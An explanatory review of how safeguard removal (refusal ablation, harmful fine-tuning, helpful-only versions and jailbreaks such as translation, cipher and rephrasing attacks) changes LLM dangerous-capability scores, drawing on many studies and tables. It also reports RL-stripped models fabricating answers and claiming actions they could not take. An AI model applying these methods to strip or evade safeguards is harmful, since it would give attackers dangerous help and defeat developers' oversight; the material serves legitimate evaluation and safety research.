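# Measuring AI misuse capability with safeguards removed, and what it does to comparisons with research usefulness

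## Why refusals distort tests of what a model can do

AI companies, and outside groups that check their work, run dangerous-capability tests on large language models. These are exams and practical exercises in fields such as biology, chemistry and hacking, used to estimate misuse capability, meaning how much a model could help a person cause serious harm. Companies and regulators use the results to decide what protections a model needs, who may use it, and whether its developer can safely let people download it. Other tests measure research usefulness, or how much a model helps with AI research. This includes alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend.

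Developers train most public models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses a test question earns no marks for it, the same as a model that doesn't know the answer. A low score on a test of hazardous biology may therefore mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge and refused. Ordinary research tasks seldom provoke refusals, so refusals lower scores on them much less.

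### What the tests measure

Evaluators need to know how much risk a model adds beyond the tools a particular actor already has, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The most direct way to find out is an uplift trial, which compares what people achieve with and without a model's help. In one study CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In another, with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people finished the laboratory work itself. Trials like these need recruits, supervision and sometimes a laboratory, so evaluators rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software can often mark.

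Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, put eight models through three molecular biology tasks. Each model worked as an agent, able to run code and use software tools, and attempted every task ten times. A program marked the answers against preset criteria and gave partial credit. For comparison, biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience did the same tasks, with up to five hours for each, and averaged between 0.20 and 0.33 out of 1. The models beat the median expert wherever they gave answers to score. (The format probably undersold the humans, as Liu and colleagues concede. A biologist would normally reach for a dedicated design tool instead of writing a script.)

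One of the three tasks concerns how DNA suppliers screen orders, and it has obvious uses for an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it on every attempt, even though the researchers had written the prompt to hide its purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which rarely refused anything, scored 0.78, compared with 0.22 for the experts. On a benign task, programming a laboratory robot, the three models that had refused scored 1.00, 0.90 and 0.73, and only GPT-5.4 refused any attempts.

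Liu and colleagues left refused attempts out of their averages, so three very capable models have no score on the screening task. If refusals had counted as zero, these models would have scored below the human experts, and a careless reader would have taken that as a measure of their ability in biology.

Sometimes a model that refuses a task also can't do it. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model) describes a test of running a harmful influence campaign autonomously. The fully trained model refused. A version that does not refuse tried, but remained well below the capability such an operation needs. Only the second result is evidence of inability, but the two would score much the same if refusals were counted as failures.

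### Two factors behind one score

Two terms help here. Ability is how well a model does a task when it tries. The compliance rate is the share of requests it attempts instead of refusing. If evaluators mark every refusal as zero, then:

*measured score = compliance rate × accuracy when the model answers*

In a hypothetical example, a model takes two tests of 1,000 questions each, one on hazardous topics and one on research. On the hazardous test, it answers 200 questions and gets 120 right, so it scores 12% even though it was right on 60% of the questions it answered. On the research test, it answers 990 and gets 495 right, for a score of 49.5%. If the evaluators removed the refusals and accuracy on answered questions stayed the same, the scores would be 60% on the hazardous test and 50% on the research test.

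| Invented test | Compliance rate | Accuracy when answering | Score with refusals | Score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 20% | 60% | 12% | 60% |
| Research | 99% | 50% | 49.5% | 50% |

Removing refusals multiplies a score by one over the compliance rate. This raises the score fivefold on the hazardous test and by about 1% on the research test, even though the model is no more capable than before.

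*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with severity in place of accuracy, computing expected harm as the compliance rate times the average severity, from 0 to 100, of the answers a model gives. Of the twelve commercial models tested in chemistry and biology, two had nearly equal expected harm for opposite reasons. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with every query, and its answers averaged 69.6 for severity. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of its answers, but the rest averaged 77.1, for a product of 69.0. Another language model scored the answers, and its scores were about 18 points higher than those of human experts, so the absolute scores are less reliable than the comparison between models.

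Evaluators can also measure ability and compliance separately. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which models almost never refuse, and compliance from 39 open-ended questions that sounded much more dangerous. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15%. OpenAI faced a different problem with each model, which a single score combining ability and compliance would have hidden.

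The jump from 12% to 60% in the invented example assumes that the questions a model refuses are no harder for it than the ones it answers. This may not be true in real tests. On another task in *ABC-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 refused more than half of the attempts and got a perfect score on the rest. It scored 1.00 with refusals left out, but would have scored below 0.5 with refusals marked as zero. Without any refusals, it could have scored anywhere between those figures, and the only way to find out is to test a version that attempts everything.

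Researchers have no agreed convention for scoring refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, excludes refused runs from the pass rate, as Liu and colleagues did. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on fifteen models. They scored refusals as zero, which they take to describe a model as deployed, and then repeated the analysis without refusals to describe the model when it complies. Five of the seven academic studies they drew on don't mention refusals.

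Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. In one of those three, it refused every game.

Refusals are also hard to count because a model can decline a task without refusing outright. One manipulation test requires the model to write paragraphs in support of a false claim. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of supporting it. When it did argue as instructed, it succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across the models. More capable models tended to decline this task more often, so the test's ranking of models was negatively correlated with general capability (rank correlation −0.57). Someone who read those scores as a measure of danger would conclude that models become less able to deceive as they improve.

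### Where refusals come from

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help. The most familiar kind is trained into the model. During or after training a model to be useful, developers also train it to decline harmful requests, which produces a safety-trained model. Its tendency to refuse is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Developers also put safeguards around a model. One is a classifier, a separate filter that detects risky topics and either blocks the request or sends it elsewhere. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) uses the term "fallback" for when the system switches to a less capable model for the answer. Anthropic released one underlying model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has additional safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant ones lifted for a small number of trusted partners.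 Their compliance rates on the same biology test can differ widely.

A fallback needs a longer formula, because a flagged request now earns some marks:

*measured score = (share the strong model answers × its accuracy) + (share the weak model answers × its accuracy)*

If a weaker model with 30% accuracy answered the 800 questions left unanswered in the hypothetical hazardous test, the combined score would be 36%, with 12% from the original model and 24% from the weaker one. That score would reflect the performance a customer gets, but not the ability of either model.

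A block can also produce an empty reply instead of a visible refusal. Jin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 failed to comply with 23.0% of their harm queries. It visibly refused 3.5% and returned empty replies to the other 19.5%, which they attribute to filtering somewhere between the model and the user. When they counted only the visible refusals, the model's expected harm rose from 58.3 to 73.0, moving it from the lowest of the twelve models to within the range of the other models. *BioSecBench-Refusal* counts refusals by the model separately from blocks by the provider. This seems right, because an evaluator has to remove the two separately, by training the refusals out of the model and switching off the filter.

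### Removing refusals and raising ability

Evaluators have three broad ways to get past refusals. One is to use a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones. It may be a snapshot, a copy saved during training, from before the developer taught the model to refuse. But developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together. Bowen and colleagues point out that no such earlier version exists in that case, so the developer has to make one deliberately. Anthropic again used a helpful-only version when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1.

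Outsiders rarely get that kind of access. They can try a jailbreak, an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer what it would normally refuse, but the answers may be less accurate than the model's best. Their other option is to change the model's weights. They can do this by fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, or by refusal ablation, which edits the model's internals to suppress refusal without ordinary retraining. Anyone can do either to an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. Researchers have measured the resulting safety gap, the difference in usable dangerous capability with and without safeguards.

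All three are forms of elicitation, which is any method of getting a model to show the most it can do on a test. Much of elicitation has nothing to do with refusals. Evaluators may give a model better tools, rewrite the prompt, build software that helps it keep track of a long task, or allow it more computing time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists flexible limits on output length and scoring the best of five attempts among the methods that companies report.

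In the formula, these general methods affect accuracy, and they can raise a research score as readily as a hazardous one. Suppose better tools raise accuracy by a fifth on both invented tests while the refusals stay in place. The hazardous score rises from 12% to 14.4% and the research score from 49.5% to 59.4%. Removing refusals, by contrast, added 48 points to the hazardous score and half a point to the research score. To interpret a change in scores, a reader therefore needs to know whether the evaluators raised accuracy or reduced refusals, not just that they "used stronger elicitation".

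Malicious fine-tuning, OpenAI's name for training a model as an attacker might, is meant both to stop refusals and to add skill in a harmful domain. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's use of it on an open-weight model and recommended ways to improve the elicitation.

METR's 2024 guidelines divide test failures into "spurious" ones, which a little training or a bug fix would correct, and "real" ones with no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a tricky technical concept. Ethical refusals count as spurious because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. METR described the scheme as reasoned guesswork that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation. European policy has since moved in the same direction. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security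 Chapter*, commit to giving evaluation teams the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, where appropriate, including a helpful-only version if one exists. They also commit to providing enough engineering support to catch refusals that might artificially lower a capability estimate.

### The claim, and two meanings of "inflated"

All this suggests that removing safeguards raises measured danger and leaves measured research usefulness roughly unchanged. That result is almost certain if models often refuse hazardous questions but rarely refuse research questions, and if removing the safeguards doesn't reduce accuracy. Both conditions depend on the particular model and method, and either could be false.

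People who make this claim often say that helpful-only testing "inflates" danger scores, which can mean two things. It can mean that the score is higher than the public product would get. That is usually true, and intended, since an attacker who steals the weights or finds a good jailbreak won't be using the product as sold. It can also mean that the score is higher than what the model can really do. This is a much more serious charge, and removing refusals doesn't by itself support it. In the invented example, the model already had the ability behind its 60% score before its refusals were removed.

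A test can still overstate ability. METR's guidelines allow evaluators to handle a spurious failure by fixing it and rerunning the task, patching it and continuing the run, or counting the run as a success. Counting a refusal as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Malicious fine-tuning can also overstate the original model's ability, because training can add skills the model lacked, although an attacker with the same resources could add them too.

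The comparison matters to people who hope to hand much of alignment research over to AI once models are useful enough to do it but before they are too dangerous to use. Whether such a period exists, and how long it might last, depends on how fast danger grows relative to usefulness. In the invented example, the ratio of the hazardous score to the research score is about 0.24 with refusals and 1.2 without them, for the same model. Someone who measured danger on the public product for one generation and on a helpful-only version for the next could wrongly conclude that danger had jumped between generations.

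Research usefulness also overlaps with danger. The EU code lists the capability to automate AI research and development among potential sources of systemic risk. With Fable 5, Anthropic added safeguards on frontier language-model development, citing worries about speeding up AI progress. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the relevant passage of the system card. If ordinary research tasks trigger safeguards like these, the 99% compliance rate in the example is too high, and removing the safeguards would raise the research score as well.

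## Open-weight models tested before and after their safeguards are stripped

Anyone can download an open-weight model, test it as released, remove its safeguards and run the same tests again. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, did this with two model families, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. The models range from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, the weights that training adjusts. The toolkit is software that lets others repeat the process.

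The researchers removed safeguards by refusal ablation and by fine-tuning. Some of the fine-tuning used harmful examples, as an attacker would. The rest used only examples with safe answers, to imitate a customer who adapts a model for ordinary work and accidentally weakens its safeguards.

Every version was tested for accuracy, compliance and answer quality. The accuracy test was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are mild enough that models rarely refuse them, and the scoring takes whichever of the four answer letters the model rates most probable, so even a model inclined to refuse gets a score. The compliance test used 1,111 open-ended questions, written for the study, about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Another language model judged whether each reply complied.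 The answer-quality test used 100 harmless trivia questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku judging the answers.

Dombrowski and colleagues estimate "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying accuracy by compliance. This is the same two-factor formula, but they measure accuracy and compliance on different sets of questions.

### Compliance rose and accuracy barely moved

The table gives the biology results in percent. Each cell shows the original model, then the version with refusals ablated, then the version fine-tuned on harmful examples.

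| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57 / 56 / 57 | 2 / 67 / 58 | 80 / 81 / 58 |
| Llama 3B | 66 / 66 / 67 | 3 / 85 / 70 | 89 / 87 / 74 |
| Llama 8B | 73 / 74 / 73 | 0 / 98 / 73 | 93 / 92 / 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 / 82 / 82 | 18 / 99 / 78 | 97 / 98 / 84 |
| Llama 405B | 85 / – / 85 | 3 / – / 80 | 97 / – / 92 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 51 / – / 45 | 74 / – / 51 | 69 / – / 55 |
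| Qwen 1.5B | 67 / 65 / 67 | 75 / 92 / 79 | 87 / 82 / 69 |
| Qwen 7B | 75 / 74 / 75 | 43 / 99 / 98 | 93 / 93 / 88 |
| Qwen 32B | 81 / 81 / 82 | 20 / 100 / 95 | 95 / 94 / 88 |
| Qwen 72B | 84 / 84 / 84 | 21 / 98 / 92 | 97 / 97 / 89 |

Ablation raised Llama 8B's compliance with dangerous questions from almost zero to 98% in biology, from 2% to 99% in chemistry, and from 1% to 98% in cyber. Its accuracy changed by at most one point in each domain. Fine-tuning the model on safe answers also raised its compliance in biology, to as much as 86%.

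There are exceptions. The smallest Qwen already complied with 74% of the biology questions, so it had few safeguards to remove, and fine-tuning on harmful examples made it less compliant and less accurate. Ablation failed on it altogether, and the researchers also couldn't make a good ablated version of the 405B model. Qwen 72B lost the most accuracy, falling from 63% to 54% on the cyber questions after fine-tuning on safe answers.

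### Why the gap grows with size

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger. This is true over the whole range of sizes, but for different reasons in the two model families.

For the ablated Llama models, accuracy times compliance was 0.38 at 1B, 0.56 at 3B, 0.73 at 8B and 0.81 at 70B. Between 1B and 8B, more of the increase came from ablation working better on the larger model than from the larger model knowing more, since compliance rose by a factor of 1.5 and accuracy by a factor of 1.3. In the Qwen family, the gap between the original and ablated models grew from 0.10 at 1.5B to 0.65 at 72B, and more than half of that growth came from the original models refusing more often as they got larger.

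The gap between the original and stripped versions' scores can also shrink while the danger grows. Under ablation, it was 0.73 for Llama 8B but only 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B, because the original 70B model already complied with 18% of the dangerous questions. A developer could narrow the gap by training a model to refuse less. The stripped version's score is therefore more useful for judging what an attacker could do with a downloaded model.

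These products are not probabilities of harm. A model that guessed at random on the four-option questions and never refused would score about 0.25. The researchers also concede that the estimate is too high if models are worse at truly dangerous questions than at the mild ones in WMDP.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two 8B models the WMDP questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even of questions they usually refused when they had to write an answer. In multiple-choice form, they were about as accurate on those questions as on the ones they never refused. So the refused questions were apparently no harder, as the invented example in the previous section assumed, though this only holds for picking an answer from a list.

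### What the multiple-choice scores missed

Fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered answer quality on harmless trivia by 5 to 23 points in the Llama models and 5 to 18 in the Qwen models. Ablation lowered it by at most 2 points in Llama and 5 in Qwen. With only 100 questions, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance, but Llama 8B's fall from 93% to 70% is unlikely to be.

That same fine-tuned model scored 73% on WMDP biology, the same as before fine-tuning. The test measures only which answer letter the model gives the highest probability, so the model can get much worse at writing answers without losing accuracy. Anyone who looked only at the multiple-choice results would have concluded that fine-tuning had not reduced the model's capabilities.

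It is less clear exactly what got worse. In a shorter write-up, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), the same team says it assesses quality independently of truthfulness, so some of the loss may be in style or coherence rather than knowledge. Either kind of loss would matter to an attacker who needs clear written instructions. Ablation usually produced more compliance and did less damage, so it gives the better estimate of the worst case for most of these models.

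### Three routes to a compliant model

The damage from fine-tuning can be far worse than this. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three ways of removing safeguards from two of the same models, Qwen 7B and Llama 8B. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for harmful ones. The third was refusal ablation.

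All three produced models that scored close to the maximum on two standard sets of harmful requests. A stricter test, which separated them better, measured how often a model complied and how often its compliant answers passed a check for valid content. The table shows both measures, along with results on harmless benchmarks. The "basic" column averages five tests of common sense and school science. The "harder" column averages six tests covering graduate-level science, multi-step reasoning, following instructions, coding and two kinds of mathematics.

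| Version | Compliance | Valid if compliant | Basic | Harder | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 24% | 84% | 59.9 | 59.2 | 62.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74% | 76% | 63.1 | 58.5 | 60.0 |
| Refusal ablation | 69% | 78% | 59.3 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 67% | 80% | 56.5 | 44.4 | 45.9 |
| Llama, original | 23% | 93% | 68.8 | 48.4 | 55.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81% | 82% | 65.6 | 48.5 | 45.0 |
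| Refusal ablation | 78% | 77% | 69.2 | 48.2 | 50.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46% | 67% | 50.6 | 15.0 | 41.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning cut the Llama model's coding score from 68.3 to 0 and its grade-school mathematics score from 76.9 to 2.4. The zero suggests that the model stopped writing code in a form the marking program accepts, rather than that it lost the ability to program, but either way it would be no use to someone who wanted working code. Its score on the graduate-level science test fell only from 30.8 to 29.3, but the original model was already close to guessing on that test, so the score had little room to fall.

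Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always do this much damage. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model and did much less. Kabir and Tiganj did not match the training settings across their methods, and they had to train the supervised version for longer to bring its compliance near that of the reinforcement-learning version. They acknowledge that some of the damage may come from those choices. They also ran each method only once per model, so differences of a point or two could easily be noise.

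The validity column matters for the two-factor formula because the ablated Llama model's compliant answers were valid less often than the original's. Had they been valid as often, the ablated model would have produced valid harmful answers to 72% of the requests, but it did so for only 60%. Either ablation made its answers worse, or the requests it had previously refused were harder to answer well. The data can't separate these explanations, but in both cases, scaling up the safeguarded model's score would have overstated the danger.

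Reinforcement learning came closest of any route to making a model more capable in general, but the evidence is weak. It raised Qwen's average on the basic tests by 3.2 points, with a 6-point gain on one test of common sense. However, it slightly lowered Qwen's average on the harder tests, and it lowered Llama's average on the basic tests by 3.2 points.

Reinforcement learning also did damage that these averages don't show. Kabir and Tiganj asked the models about things that don't exist and counted how often they made up an answer. The original Llama did so 16% of the time, the ablated version 12.5%, and the reinforcement-learning version 97%. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen's rate from 61% to 99%. The reinforcement-learning versions also claimed to have taken actions they had no means of taking. A little further training in admitting such limits cut Llama's rate of made-up answers to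 2%, and it still complied with most harmful requests. The tendency to accept anything can therefore be separated from compliance with harmful requests, but evaluators have to know to test for it.

### Side effects of refusal ablation

Ablation did the least damage in both comparisons. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method, also found little damage, with one exception. It showed that refusal in 13 open models depended largely on one pattern of internal activity, and that suppressing this pattern stopped most refusals. In the largest model of each of the five families tested, scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points, and scores on grade-school mathematics changed by between −0.7 and +1.5.

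The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Arditi and colleagues note that many of its questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics models refuse. On that reading, the model has lost some of its reluctance to go along with a bad premise rather than forgotten any facts. The ablated models in the three-route comparison lost 2.7 and 4.2 points on the same test, so the effect seems real but modest.

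Other side effects don't show up on ability tests. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had original and ablated versions of two newer models predict whether shares would rise or fall, 21,600 times in total. The original models never refused, so ablation had no refusals to remove. Yet the ablated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one family and 7.4 in the other. When the prompt required them to criticise their own predictions, they also used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Neither version could predict the market, so ablation changed the models' outlook rather than their skill.

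Ablation can also damage a model's abilities. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested several variants on three small models. Knowledge and common-sense scores changed by less than two points, but changes in grade-school mathematics scores ranged from +1.5 to −18.8, with both extremes coming from the same model under different variants. Results from a single edit are therefore weak evidence of what a model can do unless the edit has been checked for such damage.

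Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) edited ten models, including recent Qwen and Gemma releases, in 42 combinations of model and method. The average change across five benchmarks ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. An additional variant, run as a control, lowered a 31B model's score by 53 points on a coding test but by only about 10 on a multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge.

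Ablation appears to reduce performance more on the hardest harmless tasks. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), it changed MMLU scores by no more than 2.1 points in any of six models. But *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four models that reason at length before answering, using competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a set of especially difficult reasoning problems, and the ablated versions generally did worse. The proposed explanation is that the internal activity behind refusal partly overlaps with the activity these models use to reason.

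### What this implies for research tasks

The FAR.AI tests contain no research tasks. Answering trivia questions is very different from designing an experiment, and even the coding and mathematics benchmarks in the other studies consist of short problems with known answers. These benchmarks do show whether a research score is likely to rise or fall when safeguards are removed.

If a model already attempts nearly every research task, its score after stripping depends almost entirely on accuracy, which these methods mostly left unchanged or reduced. Its research score should therefore stay flat or fall slightly, and a clear rise would be a reason to check whether the original model had been refusing research requests. Models can refuse even harmless requests, and ablation significantly reduced such refusals in 41 of Young's 42 edits from 2026.

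A small loss of accuracy could matter more in research than on a benchmark, because research involves long chains of steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all be right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes only 36%. Real systems can correct some of their mistakes, so the true effect is probably smaller. But none of these studies could have detected a one-point loss, which is well within what they treat as noise.

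The three-route comparison used only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and most of the ablation studies stopped at about 32 billion. FAR.AI's largest model, a Llama model from 2024, lost 5 points of answer quality when fine-tuned on harmful examples. This was the smallest loss among the Llama models, which might mean that larger models lose less quality. In the Qwen family, though, the 7B model also lost 5 points and the 72B model lost 8.

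## Jailbreaks as a measuring tool and the accuracy they cost

Fine-tuning and ablation both require a model's weights, which the leading American companies don't publish for their strongest models. An outside evaluator can ask the developer for a helpful-only version instead. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the kinds of access a company could grant before release, but evaluators often get less. Usually they can only send prompts and read the replies, and they have days rather than weeks to do it. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's Code of Practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

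Companies have reasons not to share helpful-only models with independent evaluators. An evaluator could misuse the model to plan a cyberattack, or accidentally leak what it learned about getting past the safeguards. The EU code's commitment to share the versions with the fewest safeguards nevertheless covers independent evaluators, according to the Future of Life Institute.

An evaluator who can't get a model without safeguards can test the public product. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, an uplift trial with 57 biology novices, 89.6% of whom reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. But when the researchers tested the models alone on one set of virology tasks, they scored refusals as zero, so those scores depend on how often the models refused as well as on their ability.

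A jailbreak that got the model to answer everything would leave only accuracy in the score, but it might lower that accuracy too.

### What a success rate counts

Researchers usually rate a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it succeeds. Success often means only that the model didn't refuse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreaks on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and judged the replies in three ways. A simple check passed any reply that contained no stock refusal phrases. A trained classifier rated how risky each reply was, and a larger language model graded whether it was specific and convincing.

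Translation-based jailbreaks succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the refusal check, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the grader. The researchers read the 50 replies the classifier had judged for one of the models and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

The grader was less strict than the classifier on another jailbreak, which scored 37.3% with the grader and zero with the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues point out that only independently labelled replies could show which judge was wrong, and they had none.

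Success rates also depend on how many times the tester tries. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 90 times has about a 60% chance of getting at least one. The researchers gave Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without a jailbreak. Every request got past the refusal check at least once, and half produced an answer that satisfied the grader.

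Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals also tended to make answers worse. They saw this both in a model without safety training and in GPT-4o on harmless exam questions.

Newer rating schemes take the quality of replies into account. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats refusal as an intermediate signal, then separately scores how far a reply endorses the harm and how far the reply enables it. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks gives a lower rating if the attacker needs expertise to sort the good outputs from the bad.

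### Making models refuse arithmetic

These schemes can show that an answer is poor, but not how much the jailbreak lowered its quality. Measuring that requires knowing the right answer and how well the same model answers when there are no refusals to bypass, and harmful requests seldom provide either. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got both by taking harmless questions with known answers, measuring the models' accuracy on them, and then making the models refuse them.

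They did this by giving some models a standing instruction not to discuss biology or mathematics, and by fine-tuning others to refuse the subject. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safety training and reworded school mathematics problems to be about bombs, drugs and similar topics, leaving the sums unchanged. They also made a version about unicorns and magic potions to check whether strange wording alone caused errors.

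Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the mathematics questions when instructed to and 95.5% after fine-tuning. Claude refused 92.8% of the reworded questions. Accuracy on other subjects hardly changed.

The researchers then applied eight jailbreaks. Two were baselines that directly undid the artificial refusals, one by a counter-instruction and the other by fine-tuning. The other six were published methods that relied on examples, automated optimisation, translation or rephrasing. The five benchmarks covered biosecurity knowledge, school mathematics and competition mathematics. For each jailbreak, the researchers calculated the share of the original accuracy that it cost:

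*jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy*

Only the questions a model answers count towards its accuracy under the jailbreak, so the tax is separate from the success rate. In the two-factor formula, it becomes a third factor:

*score under a jailbreak = compliance rate × original accuracy × (1 − jailbreak tax)*

### The 2025 results

The most damaging jailbreak, a rephrasing method, reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%. Llama 70B normally got 93.9% of the school problems right, so a loss of that size would leave it with about 8% right. The counter-instruction did not reduce accuracy on school mathematics or biosecurity, and fine-tuning and the example-based jailbreak reduced it only a little. The results for these three methods show that the models still had their abilities after learning to refuse, and that the more damaging jailbreaks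 caused the larger losses.

A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. Some jailbreaks that got answers about equally often differed widely in how many of those answers were right. On Claude, two rephrasing methods got answers to over 99% of the questions, yet the jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by up to 26%. Someone checking only for refusals would count wrong answers as successes. In one example, a jailbroken model worked through a problem about smugglers' pay in detail but mishandled the pay rises and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

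Jailbreaks didn't consistently remove a larger share of a model's accuracy on harder questions. On the most difficult competition problems, the worst jailbreak removed more than 80% of Llama 70B's original 44.5% accuracy, but the same method removed an even larger share on school mathematics. Most jailbreaks also removed about as large a share of accuracy from the 405-billion-parameter Llama as from the 8-billion-parameter one.

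A model newly taught to refuse arithmetic may not behave like one with extensive safety training, and only the Claude experiment used a model's real safeguards. Nikolić and colleagues asked leading developers to give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training, so that researchers could directly measure how much accuracy jailbreaks take away on harmful tasks.

### The tax on newer models

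*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), by four researchers at Anthropic, reported much smaller accuracy losses on stronger models. The researchers tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from people with experience of attacking deployed safeguards. They used five multiple-choice benchmarks of harmless science questions, mostly biology, which the models would have answered without a jailbreak. For each jailbreak, and for the comparison without one, they tried ten ways of prompting and kept the best score.

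The table shows average accuracy across the five benchmarks, calculated from the published scores for each. The last column shows the average of the accuracy losses on each benchmark.

| Claude model | No jailbreak | Jailbroken | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
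| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

The figures of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort are relative losses, like the 2025 jailbreak tax. Haiku's score fell by 20.4 percentage points, about a third of its original score. The two studies count answers slightly differently. Zhu and colleagues divide correct answers by all questions, so a question the model fails to answer counts as wrong.

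Most of the 7.7% loss comes from one test. On DNA cloning questions, the jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy at maximum effort from 97.0% to 73.2%, a relative loss of about 25%. Its average loss on the other four tests was 3.5%, and on one of them it lost nothing. The jailbroken Opus also scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five tests.

The mix of jailbreaks probably explains part of why capability helped here when it hadn't in 2025. Nineteen of the 28 disguise the question with a cipher, and a model that can read the cipher recovers the original question intact. In transcripts from three Claude models, success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Rephrasing, the kind of jailbreak that reduced accuracy most in 2025, can alter the question itself, and even a more capable model can't recover information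 that the rephrasing removed. This can't be the whole explanation, because one of the rephrasing methods that reduced accuracy most in 2025 included an instruction to preserve the core of the question. Jailbreaks without ciphers also reduced accuracy far less for Sonnet 4 and its successors than for Haiku 4.5.

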